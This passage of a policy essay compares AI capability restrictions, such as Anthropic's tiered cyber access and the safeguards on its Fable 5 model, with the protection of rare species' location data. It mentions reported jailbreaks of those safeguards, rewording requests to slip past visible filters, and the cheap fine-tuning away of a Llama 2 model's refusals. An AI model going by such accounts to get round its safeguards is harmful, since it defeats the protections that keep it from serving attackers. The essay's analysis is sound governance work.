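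Anthropic did give a reason for secrecy. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said that visible safeguards have to be robust and take longer to build because people can probe them. An attacker who sees every refusal can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. iNaturalist prevents a similar trick, in which someone searches smaller and smaller areas to locate a hidden plant, but it still tells everyone that the locations are blurred.

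An AI developer can also limit repeated attempts or close accounts. Anthropic's safeguards for hacking and biology were visible from the start and seem to have held up fairly well. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a short test. Visible safeguards can evidently be strong, so a developer that wants to hide one should have to explain why.

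### Review dates and conditions

Chapman's review dates may be years away, which is too slow for AI. If other developers catch up in about a year, a restriction that nobody reviews for two years may be withholding an ability that anyone can buy from those developers.

Anthropic promised to publish what it had learned from Glasswing within 90 days, but that deadline didn't cover reconsidering who had access. It said only that it would narrow the biology block as soon as possible, but it revised both access and the block within months.

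It also had a commercial reason to do so, because a company earns more when more people can use its best model. A herbarium earns nothing by releasing an orchid's location, so the main danger is that everyone forgets the restriction and it stays in place. An AI developer may instead lift a restriction too early. Setting a date does not prevent that, so the developer should also publish the conditions for lifting the restriction in advance, roughly as the night parrot's guardians did when they waited for secure sites. For a hacking model, one condition might be that partners have fixed most of the serious flaws it found.

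Expiry or review dates matter more for restrictions that cost the developer little. A limit on helping rivals build AI models could easily outlast its justification, because the developer has no financial reason to remove it.

### A fair way in

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
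|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

This is clearer than most procedures for getting species data, because applicants know what evidence they need and roughly how long they will wait. An individual has to provide government identification and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials can qualify for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. Wildlife custodians could copy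 that alternative to help applicants who are competent but not well known.

The scheme also has weaknesses. Independent researchers can't get beyond the first tier, however skilled they are. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but the guide doesn't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. It also gives no figures for applications or refusals, and a lack of such figures makes access to species records hard to judge too. Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier with the US government, which may deter a power company in another country from applying.

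Each developer also runs its own access scheme. A researcher who wants to compare restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI needs approval from both, just as the ecologist had to write to six data partners about one orchid. Australia's shared request service would be a good example to follow. Developers could agree on one application form and one identity check while still making their own decisions.

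### What evaluators need to see

People who test models for dangerous abilities need more access than most other users. They often don't get it, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). For instance, the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety group, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

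Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can ask questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine all the model's internal workings and train it further. The researchers also classify access by how much evaluators learn about the model's training and safeguards, and by how much time they have, from none before release to more than 20 working days.

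Giving evaluators more access to a model makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability. A model may fail a test because it can't do the task or because a safeguard stopped it, and an outsider who sees only the answer may not know which. But an evaluator with a version that never refuses could misuse it or leak what they learn. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers let evaluators run some of the deeper tests through a controlled interface, without giving them the model's parameters.

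Fable 5's safeguards have already caused problems for testers without special access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests in which the model passed 22.0% of tasks overall, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%, because the safeguards interfered. Scores with the safeguards on may soon be out of date, since Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, but testing without them would measure a model that the public can't use.

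Evaluators could test the model with and without its safeguards and report the difference in scores. Developers could publish the date of each change to the filters so that readers know which version each score applies to.

### Supervised use or a copy?

When people use a model through a developer's interface, the developer can fix mistakes after release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way round the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. This led to export controls that took the model offline three days after launch. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the model returned on 1 July. If users had held their own copies, Anthropic could not have added the filter to them.

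The repair, a new filter, also stopped harmless requests more often during routine programming. Supervision also requires monitoring users. For example, Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, which some organisations with confidential data may not accept.

Supervised use also makes every user dependent on the supervisor. The US order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every user. Some organisations using Mythos 5 for defence waited two weeks to regain access, and others waited longer.

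The suspension may have withheld almost nothing from attackers, because nobody had first checked what they could already do. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, though the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The first of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, allow. GBIF applies the same test of marginal uplift to species records. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

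### Build defences before widening access

Tulloch and colleagues recommend releasing a location once guards or fences make it safe. For a hacking model, the equivalent of guards and fences is fixing the flaws it can find. Besides offering free use of the model, Anthropic gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It later added a $35 million fund of credits, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

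Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many unfixed flaws. Each hash is a string of characters computed from the details of a flaw. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check that they match. Ecologists could use the same method to prove that they had found a rare species at a certain place without revealing where, provided they included a long random code so that nobody could identify the place by trying every possible location.

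The defences were far from complete when Anthropic released Fable 5. The company had said that defending the world's software might take years, and it relied on filters, not finished repairs, to keep the dangerous abilities away from the public. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until users install the fix. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Mythos Preview can exploit poorly defended systems, and it expects more models like it. It advises getting the basics right, including regular updates, access controls and good logs.

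Ryan and colleagues' score, which weighs an option's benefits against its costs and the chance of a leak, can show how much such defences are worth. In the invented example, openness had a benefit of 100 and a cost of 80, while partial secrecy had a benefit of 70 and a cost of 20. For AI, partial secrecy could mean access for approved users only. A "leak" then has to include another developer releasing a similar model. If C_p is the cost when the ability is public, and p is the chance that it becomes public anyway, open release wins when:

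100 − C_p > 50 − p(C_p − 20)

Rearranging gives p > (C_p − 50)/(C_p − 20).

| Cost if public (C_p) | Open release wins when p is above |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.83 |
| 800 | 0.96 |

Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else makes the ability public. The chance that this has happened passes 50% in the seventh month, so at a cost of 80, restriction is better for only about half a year. At a cost of 800, it remains better until the 31st month.

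Restricting access to a model can be better than releasing it openly and still do more harm than good. If the harm is 800 and the probability of a leak is 0.3, restricted access scores −184, compared with −700 for open release. Its score is positive only if the chance of a leak is below about 6%. A developer in that position should also ask whether to build the model at all, although not building it avoids the harm only if nobody else builds one.

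Defences lower C_p. If they cut it from 800 to 80, the threshold for release falls from 0.96 to 0.5. Each unit they remove from C_p improves the score for open release by one and the score for restricted access by p, so defences help under either policy. They help a restricted model most when secrecy is likely to fail.

### Putting dollars on the options

The numbers in that example are invented. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate real ones for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the extra attempts AI would make possible in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. For example, it assumes that a model like Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts a year to take over large companies' networks for ransom. If 60% succeeded and each success cost $4 million, the extra harm would be $12 billion a year.

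They added up ten types of attack and then adjusted the total for how the developer released the model.

| Who can use the model | Exposure relative to public access | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Approved users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
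| The developer's own staff | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The risk of releasing a dangerous model only to approved users depends on who wants to misuse it. An unskilled criminal would rarely pass an identity check, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate company.

Anterola and colleagues used a rough limit of $1 billion, taken from a California law that defines catastrophic risk. By their figures, staying below this limit requires reducing access to about 1.5% of the public level. Approved access achieves this, but filtered public access does not.

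They stress that the exposure figures are guesses, and the result for approved users depends heavily on them. They assume that limiting access to approved users would give skilled criminal gangs 0.9% of the exposure that public access would. If the figure were 5%, the total for approved users would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion, just over the limit. The figure for filtered access may be too pessimistic for Fable 5, whose filters stopped it from making any progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, but nobody in those tests was trying to get round the filters.

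The 60% success rate comes from an AI Security Institute test in which Mythos Preview completed a full attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. A real company may have staff who notice the attack, and the institute was still planning tests with active defences.

Most of the $67.9 billion also has little to do with advanced hacking. About $50 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and similar crimes, and the calculation includes that harm even for a model that never completes the test attack. The ability to complete the attack adds about $18 billion. A developer deciding whether to release a stronger model should probably use the $18 billion figure, since weaker models are already available.

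The calculation also leaves out what defenders gain from AI. When Anterola and colleagues cut their estimate of harm from the simpler crimes by up to 75%, $30.7 billion in harm remained. Their main conclusion, that unfiltered public access would cause more than $1 billion in extra harm a year, therefore holds even if their estimates are far off. But this is gross harm, so it doesn't establish that release would do more harm than good.

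Their most useful contribution may be a list of what to measure, including how often identity checks accept the wrong person, how often jailbreaks work and how often thieves take over approved accounts. Developers could collect much of this data now. Wildlife custodians could record some of it too, such as how often an applicant turns out to be an impostor.

### One developer can undo the others' restraint

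When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in April, it classed the model as highly capable at hacking under its published rules, which required extra safeguards. Anthropic's rules had no threshold for hacking, even though its Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network, where GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but its rules didn't require it to.

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard under which every developer would have to add safeguards once a model could complete the full attack within a fixed computing budget. To prevent one lucky run from triggering this requirement, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But a single success is enough to meet that condition. With one success in ten runs, the lower end is about 0.25%. Requiring two or three successes would do what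 they intend.

A common minimum works only if everyone with a comparable model accepts it. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its safety framework that its measures protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. A single release of open weights could make the others' restrictions largely pointless, because anyone could run the model without its filters. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this, because users can undo that training. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did so with a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200.

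For the same reason, a safety test of an open model may be a poor guide to how the altered copies people make will behave. Coarsening coordinates is a more secure protection, because nobody can recover the missing decimals from the published record alone, whereas a model with open weights may still contain the knowledge its developer trained it not to share.

### The case for open weights

Toh and Jain oppose open weights for the most powerful models, but they accept that openness has benefits. People can run an open model privately, adapt it to languages that big companies neglect, and repeat one another's experiments. Outsiders can examine the model's internal workings without asking permission, access that evaluators rarely get to closed models. In 2024, a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended preparing to act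 if that changed.

The strongest argument for openness may be that secrecy can concentrate power. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that it could give a few wealthy groups and countries disproportionate control over AI, and that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm they turn down may lose business to one they approve.

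The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 is an example of this worry. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers of dangerous AI, but those developers are also its competitors. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, replied that if the aim is to slow AI down, the company with the best model should stop using it for AI research and let everyone else have it. His proposal would be hard to enforce, and rivals could still use the model to catch up. But he identified a conflict of interest that most wildlife custodians don't have, because they don't sell the species they protect.

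Supporters of openness can also argue that society will have to cope with these abilities anyway. If restrictions last only about a year, effort may be better spent on faster repairs and stronger systems than on deciding who is trustworthy. Open models can help with this. Epoch AI mentions that AISLE, a start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Many defenders could run such models immediately, without applying for access.

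This is a good argument for opening models whose abilities are already widespread, and Toh and Jain would also keep weaker models open. It is less convincing for a model well ahead of the rest, because stronger defences take time to build and nobody can recall the weights if those defences prove too weak. A developer could instead follow GBIF's rule for species records and publish a model's weights once its dangerous abilities were readily available elsewhere. It would have to compare its model with the most capable open model, not the average, or small increases in dangerous abilities could add up to a large one over several releases.

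For models that stay closed, the worry about power is a reason to take some decisions away from the companies. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established institutions to govern these decisions, as they do in biology and computer security. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be the best host for large projects like Glasswing. In October, its rules still let it narrow or withdraw a user's special access at its "sole discretion" if it saw activity that broke its policies.
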